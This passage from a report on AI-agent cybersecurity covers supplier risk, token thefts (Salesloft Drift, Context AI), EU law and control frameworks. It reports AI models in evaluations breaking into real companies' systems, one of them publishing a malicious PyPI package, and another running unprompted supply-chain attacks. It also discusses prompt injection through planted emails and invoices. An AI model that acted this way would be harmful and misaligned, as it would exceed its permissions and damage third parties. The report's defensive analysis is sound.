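| Developer that hosts the model | Every email, contract and chat message the agent sends to the model | The model's behaviour and the filters around it | An update in March that makes the agent read invoices differently |
| Author of a tool or MCP server | Whatever passes through the tool, and any system whose credentials it holds | The tool's code and the description the model reads | A version published the day after the review |
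| Software company whose agent holds the company's tokens | Every system those tokens open | Its features and its own suppliers | Accounts that employees opened without asking |
| Owner of an outside agent, such as the paper supplier's sales agent | Whatever its login or the public website allows | The agent's model, instructions and tools | The whole relation, if nobody knows an agent is using the login |

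### The developer of the model

A company that rents its model sends the developer everything the agent reads, including the contracts. The developer can also change how the agent behaves by updating the model or its filters. Commercial providers' filters, for example, blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse its own logs. A company might learn from a questionnaire that the developer encrypts customers' data and deletes it after 30 days, but it won't learn how next month's model will respond to an invoice containing the instruction "pay this one first".

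Some developers offer dated versions of a model, which should stay the same until the developer withdraws them. The company could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier can update it remotely, but it would then have to maintain those machines. Three recent open-weight models also resisted planted instructions very poorly in tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

### Tools and MCP servers

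The company can run an MCP server that somebody else wrote on its own machines, or connect to one that the supplier runs. If it runs the server itself, it can inspect the code and decide when to update it. If the supplier runs the server, the company never sees the code and the supplier can replace it at any time.

Malicious software packages are an old problem, but agents make it harder to predict which components a program will use. A programmer normally specifies each component, whereas an agent's model chooses tools by reading descriptions written by their developers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The developer of a currency converter could therefore get more agents to use it by calling it the most accurate one available. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive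 language. They also warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported an impostor of this kind. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service, but Postmark hadn't published it. The first fifteen versions worked normally, but the next one also sent a copy of every email to an outside address. A company that had reviewed the package a few weeks earlier would have found nothing wrong, and its agent's emails would still have arrived as usual after the update.

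Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required authentication. Scans of this kind cover servers that anyone on the internet can reach, so the result is weak evidence about servers inside company networks. It is more relevant to servers that suppliers run for their customers, which often have to be reachable from outside.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

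Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, a sales software company, bought it in 2024. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores customer records and support requests, and some connected it to their email. Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen copies of the tokens to take data from Drift's customers. The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* gives the preliminary findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches. The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account for months and later stole the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. When The Hacker News (2025) reported these findings, nobody knew how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

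| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| August 8 to at least August 18 | The attacker copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active Drift tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare, one of the customers |
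| August 28 | Google warns that tokens for all of Drift's connections may be compromised |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |
| September 7 | The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumes |

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected by the breach, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). By early September, 22 had confirmed that they were. The true number is probably between these figures, because the first may include organisations that were not affected and the second leaves out victims that kept quiet. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) names three security companies among the affected customers, so even experienced buyers had trusted this supplier.

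The attacker copied records of customers, users, sales and support requests, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that these credentials were the main aim. Salesloft first indicated that the theft hadn't affected customers without a Salesforce connection, but Google's investigators then found that the attacker had also stolen email tokens. They advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

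Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, published an unusually detailed account of its losses (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker took the text of its support cases but not the attachments. Some customers had pasted keys into their messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse. Cloudflare's customers were therefore at risk from one of Cloudflare's suppliers, which they may never have heard of.

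The final export, on August 17, took just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned that it was involved three days after that. Revoking the tokens prevented further theft but couldn't recover the stolen support cases.

Most of this was ordinary token theft. The attacker didn't need to mislead the chat agent, and could have stolen the same tokens from a calendar software supplier that held them. Salesloft said that no weakness in Drift caused the campaign, according to SecurityWeek.

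Drift held so many tokens because a chat agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach. As a result, one supplier accumulated lasting access to the records of hundreds of companies. An agent that also updates records or sends payments needs permission to make changes, and anyone who stole its tokens could make changes too.

### The supplier that nobody had approved

A similar theft in 2026 started with an app that one employee had connected. In June 2025, Context AI had released a consumer office suite with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees signed up for the suite with a work account. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let these permissions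 apply to its company Google Workspace.

In March 2026, Context AI discovered that someone had broken into its cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' tokens.

Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into Vercel's systems and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings a program loads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel had let customers mark variables as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading them back, but the exposed ones weren't marked. Vercel notified the affected customers and recommended that they replace their credentials immediately. It closed the incident on October 16, about six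 months after disclosing it.

Vercel emphasises the break-in at Context AI, while Context AI points to the broad permissions and Vercel's settings. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the stolen token would have been far less useful with narrow permissions.

A yearly questionnaire could not have covered this supplier, since Vercel had no contract with it and Vercel's purchasing staff had no reason to know it existed. Vercel's customers were one step further removed, and even one that had vetted Vercel carefully could still lose a database password because a Vercel employee had used this supplier for help with presentations.

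### One tester, four developers

Model developers also depend on suppliers, such as Irregular, which tests unreleased models for dangerous cybersecurity skills by having them attack simulated companies. In tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations. The test machines had a live internet connection, although the models' instructions described a simulation. In the main case, Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real domain, as Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains.

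Such incidents were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* reports that Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 and grouped them into three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had found four incidents by the time it had searched 481 million transcripts, all in tests by the same partner.

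It's hard to blame one party. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas OpenAI described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular built the test environment and chose the name. The developers were testing models without their public products' safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that, according to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it. A routine test of the boundary by either side should have revealed it sooner.

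Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be a problem with what the models can do. The misconfiguration explains why the same thing happened to four developers, but it doesn't fully account for what the models did with the internet access it gave them. Anthropic first described its incidents as an operational failure rather than a failure of the model's alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still blamed operational security, but also named two problems with its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

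Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30 and Meta in the first week of August. Google confirmed only in mid-September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later described all the disclosures as one underlying issue. A critic quoted by The Record objected that incidents with a shared cause are not a single incident. For supplier management, the number of causes and the number of incidents both matter, because one repair may remove a shared cause, but every organisation that a model broke into needs its own notification.

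A company renting a model from one of these developers had probably never heard of Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) advises buyers to ask who tests the model, what network boundaries apply and how the contracts divide liability. The answers may matter less to an ordinary customer than to a company that commissions tests, since Anthropic says its tests ran separately from customer data.

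### Agents that belong to somebody else

The organisations that the models broke into had no contract covering the tests. Any company with a website can be in the same position, because outside agents may use its systems without its knowledge. If the paper supplier's sales agent logs in to the company's invoice portal, the company can ask the supplier about it. With an unknown agent, the company can only limit what each visitor may do, for example by allowing each login to read only its own invoices and submit at most twenty an hour.

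Outside agents can also endanger software that other people rely on. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in PyPI, a public registry where programmers download Python components. Anadolu Agency reported that the package ran on 15 systems. The model was trying to complete a test, so programmers who check only for human attackers' motives might not expect such a package.

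In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In September, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks in a simulation without being asked to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers had switched off cyber safeguards in both cases, so neither result indicates how often a publicly available agent would behave this way.

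### How likely is at least one compromise?

Suppose the procurement agent depends on 12 outside components, and each has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year. If the components fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

A 2% risk may seem small to the person approving each component, but the company as a whole should expect a compromise about once every five years.

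But the components may not be independent. Suppose the tools for translation, invoice reading and contract search come from three companies but all send text to the same model provider. A break-in at that provider could affect all three tools on the same day. In the next table, each component's yearly risk stays at about 2% and only the source of the risk varies.

| Source of each component's 2% risk | At least one compromised | All 12 compromised by the same event |
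|---|---|---|
| Its own weaknesses | 21.5% | 0% |
| Half its own weaknesses, half a shared provider | 12.2% | 1% |
| Only the shared provider | 2% | 2% |

In every row, the company averages about 0.24 compromised components a year. With a shared provider, bad years are less common but much worse. A company that planned for one broken tool at a time could lose all its tools in the same hour.

The 2% is invented, and nobody has good figures for the real risk of an MCP server. Whatever the risk is, a problem at one shared supplier can affect many customers. Salesloft's token store exposed hundreds of customers at once, and Irregular's test environment affected four competing developers.

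Using two model providers helps with break-ins and outages, but less with prompt injection. A planted email that misleads a robust model may well mislead the backup model too, as CAISI's competition showed.

### Which controls would have helped?

A company with a small budget should probably start by blocking unapproved connections and narrowing the permissions of the tokens that suppliers hold. These measures would have done the most against the thefts at Drift and Context AI.

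A list of approved apps is a good defence against connections like the one at Vercel. An administrator can stop employees from connecting unlisted apps to their work accounts, although employees who wait weeks for approval may use personal accounts instead. The list should name each tool's publisher and version, because postmark-mcp would look legitimate to someone who checked only its name.

Pinning the version would have protected a company that had installed one of the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp. But pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review new releases regularly. A company can't pin an MCP server that the supplier runs unless the supplier agrees to keep an old version available.

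Tokens with narrower permissions would have limited the theft from Drift's customers. A website chat agent may need to create a support case, but it probably doesn't need to export every case from the past five years. Cloudflare also recommends accepting a supplier's token only from known network addresses. A thief could then use a stolen token only from inside the supplier's own systems.

Cloudflare now replaces its credentials for such connections every week. The attacker first logged in about four and a half days before the final export, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two. A replacement in that window could have prevented the export only if the attacker couldn't steal the new token from the same place.

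A component inventory shortens the search after a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. The agencies refer buyers to CISA's guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. For an agent, the company also needs to list the model and its version, the MCP servers, every outside app that holds a token, and the person responsible for each. Vercel published the identifier of Context AI's app so that other organisations could check whether anyone there used it, which takes minutes with an up-to-date inventory.

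Notice of model changes gives the company time to test. The company could keep 200 old invoices, including some with wrong amounts and planted instructions, and run them through each new version before the agent uses it. A contract might require 30 days' notice, with an exception for urgent security repairs. A small customer may not get such a term from a large developer. It can instead ask for a dated version of the model and watch for the withdrawal date.

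Incident-reporting terms in supplier contracts need careful wording. If a supplier must report stolen tokens within 24 hours, the 24 hours start only when it learns of the theft, which took Context AI about a month. A duty to report any break-in to the environment where the tokens are stored would have applied from March. Vercel had no contract with Context AI, so neither term would have helped it.

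The contract should also let the customer see how the supplier's agent used each token. At Cloudflare, the attacker deleted the main record of the export, and staff reconstructed it from other logs. Cloudflare warns that logs of connections between two outside services can be hard to collect, so a company should confirm before an incident that it can get them.

An exit plan covers how the company would work without a supplier. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new credentials, which is much easier with practice. The procurement agent's company should know whether its buyers could enter invoices by hand for 18 days, the time between the Drift revocation and the return of Salesloft's connection. Leaving a supplier also means replacing the credentials it held. Vercel warned customers that deleting their Vercel accounts wouldn't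 be enough, because stolen keys could still open the customers' other systems.

### What EU law requires

Three EU laws make some of these recommendations mandatory. None was written specifically for agents, so they apply to an agent's suppliers as they do to other technology suppliers.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties concerning suppliers and components | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
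| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Keep a register of technology contracts; include required terms; assess dependence on single suppliers; plan exits from important services | Since January 17, 2025 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport | Manage the security risks of direct suppliers | Through national laws, which were due by October 17, 2024 |
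| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU | Check outside components; keep a software bill of materials; repair vulnerabilities | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |

DORA is the most demanding for a company that buys an agent. If the company with the procurement agent were a bank, its contract would have to require the supplier to help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supported a critical or important function, the contract would also need audit rights and an exit period. The supplier would have to report developments that could materially affect its service. A major change to the model might count as such a development, but the bank would be wise to specify this in the contract.

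The laws also set deadlines for reporting to authorities. Under DORA, a financial company must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act sets similar deadlines for manufacturers that learn of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security.

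These duties leave gaps for agents. NIS2 concentrates on direct suppliers, so a Vercel customer's review of its own suppliers could easily have missed Context AI. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that a company installs, but usually not a service that runs entirely on the supplier's machines, unless a product needs that service to work. The act also largely exempts people who publish free software without a commercial purpose, possibly including the author of a popular MCP server. A manufacturer will have to check such a server before building it into a commercial product, but only from December 2027.

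## Do agents extend conventional cybersecurity or require a replacement?

European law mostly treats an agent's suppliers like any other technology suppliers, but security specialists disagree about whether to treat agents as just another technology in the rest of security. Some would extend the existing frameworks, some would replace them, and others would keep the principles but build new mechanisms. For the company with the procurement agent, the answer determines whether its security team adds the agent to its existing rules or starts a separate programme.

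### The case for extension

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage agents within established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent is an IT system. It runs on software and hardware, uses networks, and faces many of the same threats as other IT.
2. Proven practices such as layered defences, identity management and monitoring work for IT systems in general.
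3. As companies put AI into more of their work, the line between AI risks and other risks disappears.

NIST reaches a similar conclusion about identity. It calls today's standards the foundation for future agent protocols, because shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad permissions have been problems for companies for decades. The thefts from Drift's customers and Context AI's users support this view, since both relied on ordinary stolen tokens.

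In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments that NIST received in March 2026 and found that extending conventional cybersecurity was the most common position. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others asked NIST to add material on agents to its existing publications. Many of these companies have presumably built products and compliance programmes around those publications, so they would bear much of the cost of a replacement.

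The weak point is the second premise, because a practice can work as designed and still not prevent the harm. The reply that told the paper supplier its rival's price passed every identity check and firewall rule. The agencies concede much of this when they say that tools and standards for agents are immature, that governance designed for people doesn't always work for them, and that checking components one at a time misses risks that come from their interaction. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that examines how a whole system of people, software and controls can reach a dangerous state.

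### The case for replacement

One reader of NIST's post objected that companies can't simply extend identity management to agents, because permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. If harm depends on how the access is used, permissions alone can't make an agent safe.

This objection is more serious when a permission can't describe the action precisely. A general permission to enter payments leaves the agent a lot of choice, but a company can narrow it to paying $4,200 to the paper supplier's existing account by Friday, which leaves almost none. Nobody can describe an acceptable email that precisely. A permission to answer the paper supplier covers millions of possible replies, including one that mentions the rival's price. The objection is therefore weak for payments and strong for correspondence. However, it applies equally to a clerk who is allowed to write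 letters, and companies still use access control for clerks.

Another reader, from the company Hushmesh, raised the problem of trust between organisations. Suppose the paper supplier's sales agent asks the procurement agent to confirm an order. A valid signature shows that the supplier's systems issued the request, but not whether the supplier protects its keys or its administrators are honest. If the sales agent involves a delivery firm's agent, the buying company depends on that firm's administrators too. The reader wants cryptographic links that would let others verify these dependencies, and argues that this requires a new architecture.

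The problem is real, but companies already depend on each other in this way when they accept another organisation's logins or certificates. A new architecture would help only after both sides had adopted it, which could take years with a supplier that is slow to update its systems. Hushmesh has worked on the problem for several years, so it probably stands to gain if NIST agrees.

Some submissions to NIST go further. Aegis Labs (2026) argues that agents are a third class of actor, separate from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. Piller (2026), in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, calls perimeter-based access controls "structurally insufficient" for agents that operate across time, tools and services. Her criticism of perimeters has merit, but zero trust addressed much of that weakness before agents became common, so it applies more to an old design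 than to current good practice.

Academic researchers also emphasise the differences. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, Mackoul (2026) calls securing agents "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier challenges. This may be true, but conventional controls can still be useful.

### Old principles, new mechanisms

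Zhou and Zhang keep two principles of conventional access control, least privilege and complete mediation (a check on every protected operation). They argue that the usual ways of applying these principles assume conventional software, where programmers decide in advance which program calls which and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data. Neither condition holds for an agent. A single call by an agent may also affect several tools and outside services, so checking only the call can miss some of its effects.

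Tallam asks what problems would remain if somebody solved prompt injection completely. One is aggregation inference, in which an agent combines permitted facts into something its user isn't allowed to know. Suppose the lease on a company's Denver office ends in June, the office has no budget after June, and its standing order for paper stops in May. A buyer may look up each of these facts. The agent can follow every access rule and still give her a summary that reveals the office is closing, which the directors haven't announced.

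Facts that are harmless separately can reveal sensitive information when combined. People who handle classified documents call this the mosaic effect, and it has no general solution with or without agents. Agents make it harder to control because they find sources as they work, so nobody may know in advance which facts they will combine. Tallam lists seven requirements for a better design, including recorded delegations, a check at every retrieval and rules about which sources an agent may combine. None of the frameworks Tallam reviewed meets all seven.

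Tallam's evidence from practice is mixed. On one company's AI platform, a gateway sometimes failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, and then silently gave the user wider access. Engineers fixed this by making the request fail. Refusing access when a check fails is an old rule, so this example supports extension at least as well as replacement. Tallam also cites a study of more than 177,000 MCP tools in which no single defence covered more than 34% of the threats, whereas a combined design covered 91%. This gap is a good reason not to replace several old controls with one new one, although covering a listed threat does not guarantee that a determined attacker will be stopped.

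This third position has the best support, and many people who call for extension seem to hold it. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters generally described agents as categorically different from traditional software, even though most wanted to keep the existing frameworks. Several commenters, including the security company CrowdStrike, asked for at least one enforcement layer outside the model. NIST's own account of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement that the basic principles remain relevant but need adaptation.

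### Are people any more predictable?

Access control works even when a company can't predict an actor's behaviour, so it isn't defeated by the unpredictability of agents, which some arguments for replacement rely on. A company restricts access to the payroll server partly because it can't predict what a clerk will do when she is tired, angry or in debt. The restriction works the same way for a script or an agent.

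However, people's mistakes vary more. If twenty clerks receive the same fraudulent email, they will probably react differently, and one of them may warn the others. Twenty copies of the procurement agent might all make the same mistake within a minute.

This weakens separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a payment can't also approve it. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of fraudulent invoices. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the share that both miss is

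0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If the second reviewer is another copy of the same model and reads the same email, it may miss nearly everything the first one missed, so the share could be close to 5%. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high, but the extra agents add much less protection if they all use the same model.

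### Does speed change the kind of risk?

For many controls, an agent's speed only increases the risk, and companies can compensate with shorter-lived tokens. Ordinary scripts have been much faster than people for decades.

Speed makes a more fundamental difference when a control depends on a person reacting in time. If a manager responds to alerts within five minutes and a clerk takes twenty minutes to process an invoice, an alert about the clerk's first step gives the manager time to stop her. The procurement agent took 13 seconds to read the email, approve the $8,400 payment and tell the team in chat that everything agreed. A manager who took minutes to respond to the same alert would be too late to prevent the approval.

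The company can restore the manager's chance to intervene by delaying when an action takes effect. For example, it could hold each approved payment for an hour, which causes little disruption if the payment isn't due until Friday. Delays are less practical for an agent that answers customers' questions while they wait.

### Does prompt injection have a conventional counterpart?

People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, although the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection has no equally reliable cure. Tallam accepts part of the comparison but argues that a cure for prompt injection would still leave plenty of work, just as programmers still had to deal with logins, sessions and permissions after they had a reliable defence against SQL injection.

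Fraud against people is a closer counterpart to prompt injection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, compares prompt injection with "reflexive control", a Cold War technique of tricking people into acting against their own interests. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) adds that an attacker can inject a prompt through an email or document without first breaking into any system. A criminal who writes to an accounts department claiming that a supplier has changed banks doesn't need to break into a system either.

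Companies have never found a way to make clerks immune to such letters, so they require a phone call to a known number and a second signature. Both controls can also protect payments made by an agent.

The comparison between an agent and a clerk is less reassuring because attackers may be able to practise more on the agent. A criminal can try only a few letters on a clerk before somebody becomes suspicious, and a letter that fools one clerk may not fool another. An attacker who knows which model a company uses may be able to rent it and test thousands of emails in private. The company can borrow controls from fraud prevention, but it should expect better-rehearsed attacks on its agent than on its staff and rely less on the agent's judgement.

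### Which controls carry over?

| Control | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules between systems | Works unchanged | A blocked connection stays blocked, whatever program tries to open it |
| Patches for known flaws | Works unchanged | A patch closes the flaw to people, scripts and agents alike |
| Backups under a separate account | Works unchanged | The company can restore its data whatever caused the loss |
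| Accounts and least privilege | Works if adapted | Each agent needs its own identity, and permissions that fit the task instead of the job |
| Separation of duties | Works if adapted | The second reviewer shouldn't be another copy of the same model |
| Activity logs | Works if adapted | Logs have to connect the steps of a task and list the outside text the agent had read |
| Incident response plans | Works if adapted | Responders also have to withdraw tokens, stop sub-agents and clean memory |
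| Supplier reviews | Works if adapted | Models and tools can change between yearly reviews |
| Checks on incoming text | Needs a new mechanism | No filter reliably separates instructions from data in ordinary language |
| Scans of outgoing messages | Needs a new mechanism | An agent can reword or combine facts, so the company has to track where they came from |
| Delegation through several organisations | Needs a new mechanism | No production-ready standard lets every system verify who started the task |

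"Works unchanged" means only that a control still does its old job. It may not cover the new risks that an agent brings.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Least privilege could belong in the last group, because Zhou and Zhang want agents to look for a plan that needs less access, which conventional access control can't do. Isolation is easier to adapt. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes a programming agent, recommends virtual machines over containers. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape. Virtual machines are an old technology that companies can already use for this purpose.

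The controls that need new mechanisms all concern what passes through an agent, whether incoming text, outgoing facts or authority delegated along a chain. A company can rely more on its existing controls if its agent works in one internal system and reads nothing from outside. Those existing controls leave much more of the procurement agent's risk uncovered.

### Where official work stands

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sorts the risks into five categories:

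- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the company sets up the agent badly, for example by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads between connected agents and tools. One agent invents an answer, for instance, and the next accepts it as true.
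- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which agent or decision caused a result.

Any system administrator would recognise the privilege and configuration categories. The behaviour category is the least familiar, because a conventional program doesn't normally look for a shortcut its programmer never considered. The agencies also list prerequisites for a company's first agent, such as strong authentication, temporary credentials and a tested incident response plan, and most of these are ordinary security measures.

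NIST's more detailed controls are still at an early stage. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that would adapt Special Publication 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system, including one overlay for single agents and one for groups of agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a NIST project page last updated on October 20, 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only draft outline on the page covers predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts. The October update added "super intelligence" to the project's name but added no controls.

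NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the separate project on agent identity. Booth and colleagues proposed applying existing standards to agents and asked whether a demonstration would help. NIST has since summarised the comments. Its project page still calls the project "potential", but Identiverse's programme for a NIST talk on November 10, 2026, calls it "planned". NIST seems to have decided to go ahead but not to have finished an example that companies can copy.

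Official work has moved faster on defining incidents. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST in March that existing definitions didn't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA included a new definition in their voluntary practices.

NIST's standards are voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use them to judge whether a company was negligent, and expect insurers and government buyers to require them. They also warn that a company whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage. This is a reason for NIST to take its time, but companies have to secure the agents they already run.

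### Low-risk tasks and wider access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many companies already use them for more than that. Most respondents to the 1Password survey said their agents could reach sensitive information. Tallam cites a report on nine agents that worked in a healthcare setting for 90 days. The agents ran under zero trust, with isolation and restricted outbound connections, and security tests still found four high-severity problems.

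The agencies' guidance isn't entirely consistent with a strict limit to low-risk tasks. The agencies note that agents increasingly support critical work in defence and infrastructure, and they set out approval rules for high-stakes actions. These rules would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. The agencies probably mean the limit as a starting point, since they advise caution until standards and testing methods mature.

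The agencies' advice also leaves fairly little for agents to do. A script can often handle a repetitive, well-defined task more cheaply and predictably. The agencies themselves suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping tasks that have little value. Agents are most useful when the steps vary, which is also when the risk is hardest to know in advance.

One argument for wider deployment, made by the technology trade association CCIA (2026), is that well-designed agents can help with long-standing cybersecurity weaknesses. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to analyse its attack logs. But a security agent needs access to sensitive logs and alerts, so a company that follows the advice strictly gives up some of this help. The industry also makes an economic argument, with the Consumer Technology Association citing annual revenue of $450–650 billion by 2030, but that figure doesn't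 help a company judge whether it can contain its agent's mistakes.

AI developers also recognise that reliability is a problem. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for work on high reliability in high-stakes uses in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability.

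Widening access in stages is a sensible compromise. The procurement agent could first suggest decisions for a buyer to check, then enter payments for her approval, and later pay small invoices to accounts already on file. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation and removing access after failures.

However, a clean record is limited evidence, because a rare mistake can stay hidden for a long time, as it can in repeated tests after an incident. If the mistake has probability p on each invoice, the company needs about 3/p invoices for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

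The next table assumes 40 invoices a day and 250 working days a year.

| Error rate to rule out | Matching reliability | Invoices without a mistake | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 300 | 7.5 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | about 300,000 | 30 years |

The company could therefore test for the lower end of the Princeton range within a few months, but it couldn't establish the upper end from one agent's record. It would also have to start counting again if it changed the agent's model or instructions. The record covers only the kinds of invoice the agent has received so far, and it provides little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack if nobody has tried one.

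Each stage therefore needs a limit that still protects the company if the record is misleading. For example, the finance system can cap the agent's payments at $500 each and $2,000 a day, which limits the amount it can pay out even if it follows instructions in a planted email unlike any in its tests.
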